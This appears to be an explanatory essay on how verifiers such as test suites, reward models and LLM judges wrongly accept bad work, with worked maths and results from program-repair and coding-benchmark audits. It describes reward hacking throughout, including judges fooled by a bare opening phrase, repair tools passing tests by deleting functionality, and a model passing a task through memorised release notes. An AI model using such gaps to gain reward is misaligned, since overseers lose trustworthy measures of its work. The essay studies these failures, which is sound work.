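# Under-specification and adversarial error: two ways verifiers wrongly accept

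## What a verifier does and how it can wrongly accept

A verifier is a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores work as a substitute for the judgement its users want. AI developers rely on verifiers because that judgement is slow and expensive. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs at each step, or about 5.3 million outputs in total, far more than any team of mathematicians and programmers could read.

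Several kinds of verifier are common. A test suite is a finite set of inputs with expected results, and a program passes only if it produces the expected result for every input. A reward model is a neural network that gives an output a numerical score. It is trained on earlier judgements, usually people's preferences between two outputs. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to decide whether an output is correct or good.

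All of these verifiers sometimes accept work they should reject, and they can do so in quite different ways. Suppose a programmer asks a language model for a function that sorts lists of numbers, and checks the result with three tests: [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3], [5, 5, 1] should give [1, 5, 5], and [7] should give [7]. The model writes a merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the two. It stops splitting when a piece has exactly one element. The function passes all three tests. But an empty list never produces a piece with one element, so the function keeps splitting it into more empty lists until the program crashes.

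Suppose an LLM judge receives a maths question, the reference answer and a student model's response, which consists only of the sentence "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marks the response correct, even though it contains no solution or answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) documented this behaviour in a range of widely used judges.

Each of the three sorting tests gave a correct verdict on its own input. The function crashed on an input that none of them covered, so the pass was misleading only as evidence that the function sorts any list. Running the same three tests more carefully would not have revealed the crash. The judge, by contrast, was given the question, the reference and the response, and its verdict on them was wrong. A more careful judge could have caught the empty response.

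### Rewards, errors and precision

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) treats a verifier as a function V(x, y) that takes a task x and an output y and returns a reward of 0 or 1. It compares V with a hypothetical error-free verifier V*, which is often too expensive to run or impossible to build. The reward V returns is the proxy reward, and the reward V* would return is the true reward. The merge sort and the empty response each have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

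The true reward depends on what the developer wants. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes correct maths answers reached through flawed steps. Accepting such an answer is a mistake if the developer wants valid reasoning, but not if the developer cares only about final answers.

A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, P(V = 1 | V* = 0). Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are right, P(V* = 1 | V = 1). A verifier with a low false positive rate can still have low precision if most of the outputs it checks are wrong. If a verifier accepts 90% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones, and 500 of a model's 1,000 outputs are right, it accepts 450 right outputs and 25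 wrong ones, so its precision is about 95%. If the task is hard and only 50 of the 1,000 are right, the same verifier with the same error rates accepts 45 right outputs and about 48 wrong ones, and its precision drops to about 49%.

Software engineers use some of these words the other way round. For them the "positive" is an alarm, so a false positive in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) is a test that fails although the code is right. A bug that the tests miss is then a false negative. Machine-learning researchers call it a false positive because they are judging the program. The two fields also use "oracle" differently. In software testing it means whatever decides if an output is correct, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the "oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect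 behaviour for a given input. Machine-learning papers tend to keep "oracle" for a verifier that never wrongly accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives formal proof checkers as its example and classes both unit tests (small tests of individual functions) and LLM judges as imperfect.

### Two failures, and where each can occur

Under-specification occurs when every check is correct but wrong outputs still pass all of them, as with the merge sort. Adversarial error is a mistaken judgement by the verifier that an optimiser (any process that selects or trains outputs to score well) can find and reproduce. The judge's tendency to favour a stock opening phrase may be an example, since a model can easily repeat that phrase.

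Test suites and learned verifiers can each contain either kind of mistake, although as a rule of thumb under-specification occurs in test suites and adversarial error in learned verifiers. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) explains testing with a function that should return true for leap years, that is, years divisible by 4, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. A suite that lists only 2023, 2024 and 2000 will accept a function that only checks for divisibility by 4, because 1900 is missing. If the tester then adds 1900 but wrongly enters "true" as the expected result, the suite still accepts the faulty function, now because the suite contains a false judgement, and it also rejects a correct function.

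Judges can also lack necessary checks. Developers often give a judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the question, and compute the reward from its rulings on each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two errors in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The judge may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, which they call verifier failure. Or the rubric may leave out something that matters, such as concision, so that a poor response still satisfies the criteria. They isolated judging mistakes by comparing the training judge with a panel of three stronger judges using the same rubric, and exposed gaps in the rubric by comparing rubric-based verdicts with those of strong judges that had no rubric.

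Test suites and reward models also differ in what they return. A test suite returns pass or fail, so two programs that both pass are tied. A reward model returns a graded score, so it usually ranks one of two outputs above the other. Strictly speaking, it has no false positives until somebody sets a threshold for acceptance. Its corresponding mistake is to score an output too high for its quality, which can place a worse output above a better one. LLM judges are learned networks, like reward models, but many of them return only yes or no, like test suites.

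Whether a verifier returns a pass/fail result or a score matters once someone optimises against it. A program that passes every test can gain no more proxy reward, but a reward model can usually give a higher score, and part of any increase may be error.

### Applying pressure by sampling and by training

Optimisation pressure is how hard a developer selects or trains outputs to satisfy the verifier. There are two main ways to apply it.

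Repeated sampling selects among a model's outputs without changing the model. With a pass-or-fail verifier, the developer can draw outputs until one passes. With a graded verifier, the usual method is best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score.

To measure how far selection has moved the outputs from where they began, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the original distribution of outputs and π the optimised one, then

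KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

To calculate the divergence in nats, we draw many outputs from the optimised distribution, take the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each has become, and average the results. In a simple case, which also appears in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, we keep the first sample that falls in some accepted set. If one output in a hundred is acceptable, each acceptable output becomes a hundred times as probable, so the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

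For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u be the fraction of the original outputs that score below a given output. For a single random draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹), which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 1.40 nats at n = 10, 5.91 at n = 1,000 and 10.00 at n = 60,000, the largest n in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats.

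Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far lower. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. A test suite has a similar effect because all passing programs tie. If a fraction p of programs pass, best-of-n with random tie-breaking moves the distribution by at most −log p, however many samples the developer draws.

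Reinforcement learning, the other way of applying pressure, changes the model itself. The model produces outputs, the verifier assigns rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded outputs more probable. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares outputs for the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* describes groups of 16, in which each output's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts 4 of the 16, each accepted output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. A false positive among the four gets the same +1.73 as the others, so the update pushes the model towards it just as strongly. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

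In training, the next batch of outputs comes from the altered model, so later outputs can be more likely to be false positives than earlier ones. When a developer samples repeatedly from a fixed model on a fixed task, the hundredth draw is no more likely to be a false positive than the first. Many training recipes subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model and its starting point, to keep the two close. Gao and colleagues warn that this divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning produces much more of it than best-of-n sampling does for a similar amount of optimisation.

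Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from a test suite or an answer checker. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term. Its method replaces the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback with a function that returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In practice, the function rewards any answer that passes the check, even if the answer is wrong.

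### Where an error comes from and how an output reaches it

A verifier may wrongly accept an output because a check is missing or because a judgement is wrong. In either case, a model may trigger the error by accident, or optimisation may steer it towards the error.

| | Reached by chance | Reached by search |
|---|---|---|
| A check is missing | A model that is trying to sort makes a slip with empty lists, which no test covers | Training favours programs that return the expected results for the listed inputs and sort nothing |
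| A judgement is wrong | A judge overlooks a bad step in a long proof and approves it | Training favours a bare opening phrase, because the judge approves it |

"By chance" describes how the output came about, not whether the verifier's error is random. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on other features of the task or output, such as a keyword. By this definition, the gap in the sorting tests causes a systematic error, because a program that fails only on the empty list will pass every time. Training could in principle reinforce an error that repeats. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

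That definition doesn't require a neural network. Egashira and colleagues took an exact checker for decimal arithmetic and added a rule that accepts any response containing the word "Certainly". The result is an ordinary program with the kind of weakness that people associate with LLM judges.

Practitioners nevertheless commonly sort errors by the kind of verifier. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based checks, including test cases, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *DeepSeek-R1*, which covers a later model, reports that the company did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they are open to reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting faults in the reward instead of doing the task. The company used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's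 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), with one exception for programs that exploit weak test cases.

The claim to be tested is that the errors of a test suite stay passive while optimisation seeks out those of a reward model. A passive error is one that a program falls into now and then, with nothing driving further programs towards it. If the claim is right, the share of false positives among accepted programs should not climb as a model trains against a test suite. Against a reward model, hard enough training should lead to overoptimisation, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. (This is one expression of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.)

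This division may be too clean. Stroebl and colleagues, who used unit tests in their experiments, warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm an error does depends less on its rate than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. If they are right, a test suite with an easily reached gap could fail in training much like the judge that wrongly accepts answers because of their opening phrases, and a reward model's errors could do little harm if the model being trained never encounters them.

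## How a test suite accepts code whose behaviour it never checks

Whether a test suite's errors stay passive depends on which wrong programs it accepts and where the programs come from. Let f be the function the developer wants, and let the suite consist of m inputs, x₁ to xₘ, each with an expected result. The suite's accepted set contains every program that returns the expected result on all m inputs, and no others. If the expected results are right, this set includes every correct program and every wrong program that agrees with f on those inputs.

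Adding a test can only shrink the accepted set. But if f takes infinitely many inputs, no finite suite can shrink that set to the correct programs alone, because a program that looks up the m listed answers and crashes on every other input will still pass.

A false positive must therefore go wrong on an input outside the suite or in a property that the tests do not measure. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python tasks. One task asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorts the shared elements but then converts them to a Python set, which does not preserve their order. The program passed because HumanEval's tests had answers such as [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and in the standard version of Python, small whole numbers often come out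 of a set in ascending order anyway. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the program puts the 8 first.

A program can also return the right answer to every input and still be too slow to use. Three of the reference solutions supplied with HumanEval's tasks were slow on inputs of reasonable size. A security hole usually causes wrong behaviour on some input, but often on one that an attacker has to construct.

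Some tests run a program on an input and then ignore most of the output. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the test scripts for libtiff, a library for handling image files. They found that 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, the usual signal that it ran without an error. A program that wrote a garbled image and exited normally would pass, so a suite like this accepts programs that produce the wrong output even on the tested inputs.

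### The chance of a false pass

Let e be the fraction of inputs on which a program gives a wrong result, under some distribution of inputs. If a tester draws m test inputs independently from the same distribution, the program passes each test with probability 1 − e, and it passes all of them with probability

(1 − e)ᵐ.

MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, and MBPP+, a version of it with many more tests, provide realistic values for m. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, reports an average of 3.1 tests per task for MBPP and 105.4 for MBPP+. A program wrong on a tenth of inputs passes 3 tests with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, and passes 105 tests with probability 0.9¹⁰⁵, or about 0.000016.

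Rarer faults are much harder to find. A program that is wrong on one input in a hundred still has about a 35% chance of passing 105 random tests. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 tests. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is 3/e, where e is the fraction of inputs on which the program is wrong.

Now suppose the developer has N candidate programs, all written before the tester draws the tests. Choose a threshold ε. A program whose error rate exceeds ε passes with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm). The chance that at least one such program passes is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, and there are at most N of them, so it is at most N·exp(−εm). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

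ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that passes has an error rate of at most ε. In the table, δ = 0.05.

| Candidates (N) | Highest error rate of a passing program, with 105 tests | Tests needed to hold that rate to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | about 30 |
| 100 | 7.2% | about 76 |
| 10,000 | 11.6% | about 122 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0% | about 168 |

The formula depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so 46 more tests can offset a hundredfold increase in candidates. This is the best theoretical argument for calling a test suite's errors passive, but it requires a reasonably large suite. With MBPP's three tests and two candidates, the formula gives an error rate above 100%, which is uninformative.

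The bound also limits only how wrong a passing program can be, not the share of passing programs that are wrong. If 10,000 candidates each fail on 1% of inputs, about 3,500 of them will pass 105 tests. All of these are false positives, although their failure rate is far below the 11.6% in the table. In the work of Stroebl and colleagues, the share of passing programs that are wrong limits repeated sampling.

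### Tests are rarely a random sample

The derivation assumes that the tester draws inputs at random and that nobody wrote the programs with the tests in mind. Both assumptions often fail in practice.

People choose test inputs deliberately, which can work better or worse than choosing them at random. A tester who thinks of the empty list will catch the faulty merge sort, whereas random lists of up to a hundred numbers would seldom include an empty one. But three examples chosen for convenience may cover less than three random ones.

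Automatic generation gives many more inputs, but they tend to resemble one another. Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus, which raised HumanEval's average from 9.6 tests per task to 764.1. For each task, ChatGPT read the reference solution and some existing tests and proposed about 30 new inputs. The tool then repeatedly altered these inputs, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and ran the reference solution to get the expected results. Because the hundreds of inputs for each task are mostly variations on those 30 or so, they are far from independent.

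Liu and colleagues also cut the enlarged suite down to an average of 16.1 tests per task. They kept tests that together executed the same branches of code as the full suite, detected the same artificial bugs, and caught the same wrong programs from other language models. The small suite was almost as strict as the full one. GPT-4 passed 88.4% of tasks on the original tests, 78.0% on the small suite and 76.2% on the full suite, so most of the reduction in false passes came from a few well-chosen inputs. If the tests had been random draws, 16 could not have replaced 764, because a program wrong on 1% of inputs would pass 16 tests 85% of the time and 764 tests about once in 2,000 tries.

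GPT-4's pass rate also depended on which tests were kept. With only enough tests to execute the same branches, it was 86.0%, barely below the original figure. With the tests that had caught other models' wrong programs, it was 78.7%, although this suite had only two or three more tests per task. Different language models evidently make many of the same mistakes, so past failures are a good guide to where the next model will go wrong.

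The claim that errors stay passive depends more on the other assumption, that nobody wrote the candidates with the tests in view. A program that looks up the listed answers is certain to pass, whatever its error rate, because its author wrote it after seeing the tests. To cover this case, N has to count every program the author might have written. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible files of 125 bytes, about the length of two lines of code. With that N, the formula requires about 7,000 tests to guarantee an error rate below 10%. The formula uses the logarithm of N, which is much smaller when a developer draws a million samples without seeing the tests.

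### The competent programmer hypothesis

Programmers managed with short test suites for decades, and one explanation comes from mutation testing, a method for measuring how good a suite is. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues wanted a finite set of inputs such that any program that agrees with the intended function f on all of them must compute f. No such set exists for arbitrary programs, so they required that the program not be "pathological". A program meets this condition if it was written by a competent programmer who understood the task well. The competent programmer hypothesis is the assumption that such a program, if wrong, is "close" to a correct one.

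In mutation testing, the tester makes many copies of a program, each with one small bug, such as < replaced with ≤. The test suite's score is the share of these copies that it rejects. The method relies on the "coupling effect", the conjecture that tests that catch simple errors will usually catch complicated ones too.

If both assumptions hold, a suite only has to reject wrong programs that are close to a correct one. The three sorting tests accept a program that stores the three answers and sorts nothing, but no competent programmer who wanted to sort lists would write it, so accepting it does no harm. The same programmer could easily forget to handle the empty list, so the suite does need to catch that mistake. A suite's error rate therefore depends on who or what writes the programs, and the same tests can be adequate for one source of code and nearly worthless for another.

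### Repairing programs without a programmer

In automated program repair, a tool writes the patch instead of a competent programmer. A "generate-and-validate" repair tool starts with a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. It tries many edits and keeps any patch that makes all the tests pass. GenProg, one of the most studied of these tools, finds statements that run during the failing tests, and deletes them or inserts code copied from elsewhere in the program. It then recombines the patches that pass more tests. The tests are its only source of information about what the program is meant to do.

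GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi and colleagues reran the patches and found correct ones for only 2. For 37 of the 55 defects, no patch gave the right outputs even on the test suite's own inputs. The suite accepted these patches because its checks were faulty, and many of the cases came from libtiff, whose test scripts relied on exit codes. For PHP, the testing setup ran its test script on the patched copy of PHP itself and could count a crash of that script as a pass. Gaps in coverage explain the other 16 defects, for which GenProg found incorrect patches that gave the right outputs on every test.

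Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Often, only one test used a feature and it exposed a bug, so removing the feature made the suite pass. One defect in libtiff was a badly written check for integer overflow, which occurs when the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it. One test made the check raise a false alarm, but no test contained a real overflow for it to catch. The patches removed the check, which reopened a vulnerability that could let a remote attacker run code.

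Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that only removes functionality, to see how well deletion alone would work. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for 2.

They also reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, after repairing the checks and adding tests that exposed the bad patches. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches. Better tests stopped the wrong patches from being accepted but did not lead to correct ones, possibly because GenProg's edits could not express the right fix for most of these defects.

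GenProg got these results without needing to search for weaknesses in the suite. For most of the defects, only one test failed at the outset, so partial fixes did not improve a patch's score and the search was close to random. RSRepair, a tool that searches purely at random, was reportedly faster. Wrong patches still far outnumbered right ones, because an arbitrary edit is much more likely to make a failing test pass than to correct the program.

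*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studied two patch-generation tools, SPR and Prophet, on a benchmark containing 69 real defects (its other 36 items were deliberate changes to the programs). The study tried 16 versions of the set of possible edits for each defect. For 45 defects, no version contained a correct patch, and for 15 of the other 24, no version contained more than one. Patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds of times as common as correct patches, and in some cases a thousand times. For PHP, whose suite had at least ten times as many tests as any other program's, they were only tens of times as common.

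Allowing more kinds of edit gave the tools a search space with correct patches for more defects, but they often found fewer of them, partly because testing took longer and partly because a wrong patch passed before the search reached a correct one. Information from outside the suite helped. Prophet ranks candidate patches by their resemblance to successful patches that people have written. The standard set of edits contained a correct patch for 19 defects, and Prophet's first passing patch was correct for 15 of them, compared with 11 for SPR, which ranks patches by hand-written rules. Prophet's ranking partly restores the competent programmer hypothesis by first trying patches that a competent programmer might have written, though Long and Rinard do not put it this way.

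People do not always satisfy the hypothesis either. In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from an introductory programming course. Each program had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the specification and one generated automatically to exercise every branch of a reference solution. They had two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, build patches using one suite, then tested the patched programs with the other. The patches often broke behaviour that the first suite had not covered. On programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break further tests as to fix them. Suites with higher coverage led to better patches.

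The students also overfitted, and the tools did no worse. The students never saw the instructor's tests and learned only how many each submission passed. They could resubmit as often as they liked before the deadline, and their grade was proportional to the final number of tests passed. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that small exercises by beginners may not represent professional work. Still, the students were trying to write correct programs, and a count of passed tests was enough feedback for some of their fixes to fit the tests better than the specification.

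### How leaky current suites are

A language model's mistakes fall somewhere between those of a competent programmer and those of GenProg. The model learns from code that people wrote, so most of its mistakes look like human ones, such as the misplaced set conversion in the HumanEval example. The EvalPlus results indicate how often a typical suite misses such mistakes.

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models on the original and enlarged HumanEval suites. They measured pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k sampled programs passes. Depending on the model, the enlarged suite lowered pass@1 by up to 19.3% of its original value and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. ChatGPT's pass@1 fell from 69.4% to 62.5%, but its pass@100 fell only from 94.0% to 91.1%, presumably because a hundred samples from a fairly strong model usually include a correct program as well as any false positives. When GPT-4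 wrote one program for each of the 164 tasks, 145 passed the original tests, and 20 of those 145 failed the enlarged suite.

Some models had more false positives than others, which changed their ranking. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored 73.2% and 71.3% on the original tests, no higher than ChatGPT's 73.2%. On the enlarged suite they scored 64.6% and 67.1%, both higher than ChatGPT's 63.4%. A suite that accepts wrong code can therefore mislead a developer who only wants to know which of two models is better.

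Eighteen of HumanEval's reference solutions, 11% of the total, were defective. One was meant to check whether a date is valid, but missing brackets in a condition made it reject 31 December 1999. None of the original tests revealed the error, so they wrongly accepted code that a person had written. Such errors also affect automatically generated tests. Tools like EvalPlus take their expected results from the reference solution, so if it is faulty, they can add tests that require the wrong result where there was previously no test. Liu and colleagues rewrote and retested all the reference solutions before using them.

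A program that passes a short test suite and fails a longer one is not always wrong. On MBPP, according to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests accept 15.3% of a base model's samples that the extended tests reject. During a training experiment, Zhang audited 2,821 programs that had passed MBPP's tests but failed those of MBPP+, and confirmed that 47.6% contained real errors (95% interval 36% to 61%). The figures for two other model families were 45% and 63%. Much of the rest reflected quirks of the suites. If HumanEval's enlarged suite has similar quirks, the drops that Liu and colleagues report overstate the number of false positives, though the proportion may differ from MBPP's.

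Test suites for larger software projects leave larger gaps in what they check. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real issues in open-source Python projects. The model gets an issue description and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened for fairness. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack by Rajan in which a known-wrong patch passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

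OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which two groups then reviewed separately. In the first group, AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision. They found that 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The second group, made up of experienced software engineers, put the figure at 9.4%.

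Both percentages may be too low because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which help find tests that reject correct work but are little help in finding tests that accept wrong work. These percentages also count tasks, like Rajan's figure, whereas the HumanEval figures count programs. A task with a large gap in its tests doesn't distort a benchmark score if every model solves it correctly.

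### Tests that reject correct work

Most of the faults in OpenAI's two audits are false negatives. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests insisted on details of implementation and so rejected many working solutions. One hidden test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentioned, and any solution that used another name failed.
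- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones a strong model kept failing. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. OpenAI also could not have learned much about false positives from this sample, because models tend to pass tasks whose tests accept wrong work.

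OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. The agents judged 27.4% of its tasks to be broken and the engineers 34.1%. Apart from low coverage, the faults were overly strict tests, prompts that omitted requirements the hidden tests enforced, and prompts that pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. (OpenAI calls the prompts with missing requirements "underspecified". The gap there is in the instructions, not in the tests, and it leads to wrong rejections.)

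Overly strict tests and gaps in coverage have the same cause in these benchmarks. Developers wrote the tests for one particular change, and for colleagues who knew the project and had often discussed the change at length. Such tests can depend on names that the change happened to use and fail to check behaviour that its author had no reason to doubt. The same suite can therefore reject a correct fix and accept an incomplete one.

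The scores on SWE-bench Pro suggest that models pass some of the unfair tasks. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the agents' count, 72.6% of the tasks were sound and another 4.1% had low-coverage tests. Together these make up only 76.7%, so the top models must have passed some tasks with other faults. The audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that memorisation may be one explanation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's later release notes.

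## How a learned reward model or judge misjudges what it does look at

A reward model returns a score for any text, even text very unlike its training data, whereas a test suite gives no result for behaviour it never runs. Which texts the reward model scores wrongly depends on how developers produce the scores.

### From preferences to a score

Developers sample two outputs from a language model for each prompt. A person marks one as better, so each record holds a prompt x, a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model altered to return a single number, r(x, y), instead of a prediction of the next word.

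Nobody tells the network what number an output deserves. Training relies instead on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. The loss for one record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores give to the choice the person made:

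loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred output scores 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. This raises the preferred output's score relative to the other's, strongly when the network has ranked them wrongly and hardly at all when the preferred output is already well ahead.

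The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt therefore doesn't change the loss. A score of 3 means that people would probably prefer the output to one that scores 2 on the same prompt, not that the output is acceptable.

An LLM judge needs no such training, since a developer can write instructions for an existing model. Its verdicts then depend on what the model learned earlier. Some developers also fine-tune a judge on examples with known verdicts.

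### Three sources of error

Some labels are wrong. If people prefer y₂ to y₁ in a share q of cases, the loss is lowest when the model scores y₂ above y₁ by log(q/(1 − q)). If y₂ is clearly better but annotators mistakenly choose y₁ 10% of the time, the best-fitting gap is log 9, or about 2.2. Random mistakes like these shrink the gap but leave the better output ahead. Mistakes that most annotators share are more harmful. If 60% of them choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the best-fitting model scores the wrong answer higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41, and more labels from the same people would reinforce the error.

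Labels can be unreliable. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset of judgements on the individual steps of maths solutions. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that agreed with people's choices on 66% to 71% of unseen pairs of summaries, depending on the model's size. Part of the shortfall is presumably because annotators disagreed with each other.

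Other errors come from features that merely accompany quality. Careful answers are often longer than careless ones, so length helps predict which answer people will choose, and a reward model learns to use whatever predicts the choice. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call such traits "survivor features". They argue that a single number cannot hold everything people value in an answer, and that easily measured traits such as length, deference and formatting survive the compression. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a language model against a reward model that scores reasoning step by step. Rewording the trained model's responses removed 43% of the gain in reward.

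The third source of error is output unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a reward model has learned the rule

r = 2c + 0.4L,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the length in hundreds of words. Between two correct answers that differ by 100 words, the rule gives the longer one a 60% chance of being preferred, which may describe the annotators accurately. Suppose also that every answer in the data had between 100 and 300 words. Correct answers then score between 2.4 and 3.2 and wrong ones between 0.4 and 1.2, so the model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. But a wrong answer of 1,000 words scores 4.0, higher than any correct answer in the data. No label could have corrected this, because no annotator ever saw an answer of that length.

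### How these errors differ from a test suite's

A test suite can err only by accepting wrong programs if its expected results are right and its tests demand nothing beyond the specification. Learned verifiers also reject right answers, and the balance between the two errors varies widely. Among the verifiers in Gupta and Joshi's survey, one LLM accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of competition maths problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which other researchers tested on different data, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

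Every program that passes a test suite gives the expected results on at least the listed inputs, and anyone who reads the three sorting tests can see that the empty list is missing. A reward model comes with no such guarantee, and it may misjudge any output, including gibberish. Developers can't find these errors by reading the model's billions of weights, because no single weight corresponds to a rule about length or opening phrases. In practice, they find them by giving the model outputs to score.

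The size of the score matters too. If a reward model scores a bad output above every good one, as in the example with the 1,000-word answer, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring output will choose the bad one. Gao and colleagues measured this effect.

Neural networks in general are prone to mistakes of this kind. An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a network err. The classic case is a photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice that cause an image classifier to label it as something else. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of the roughly 150,000 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.04, since most of the changes cancel. Changing each one in whichever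 direction raises the score moves it by about 15. A network can therefore be very reliable under random disturbance and still fail badly when someone deliberately searches for changes that fool it.

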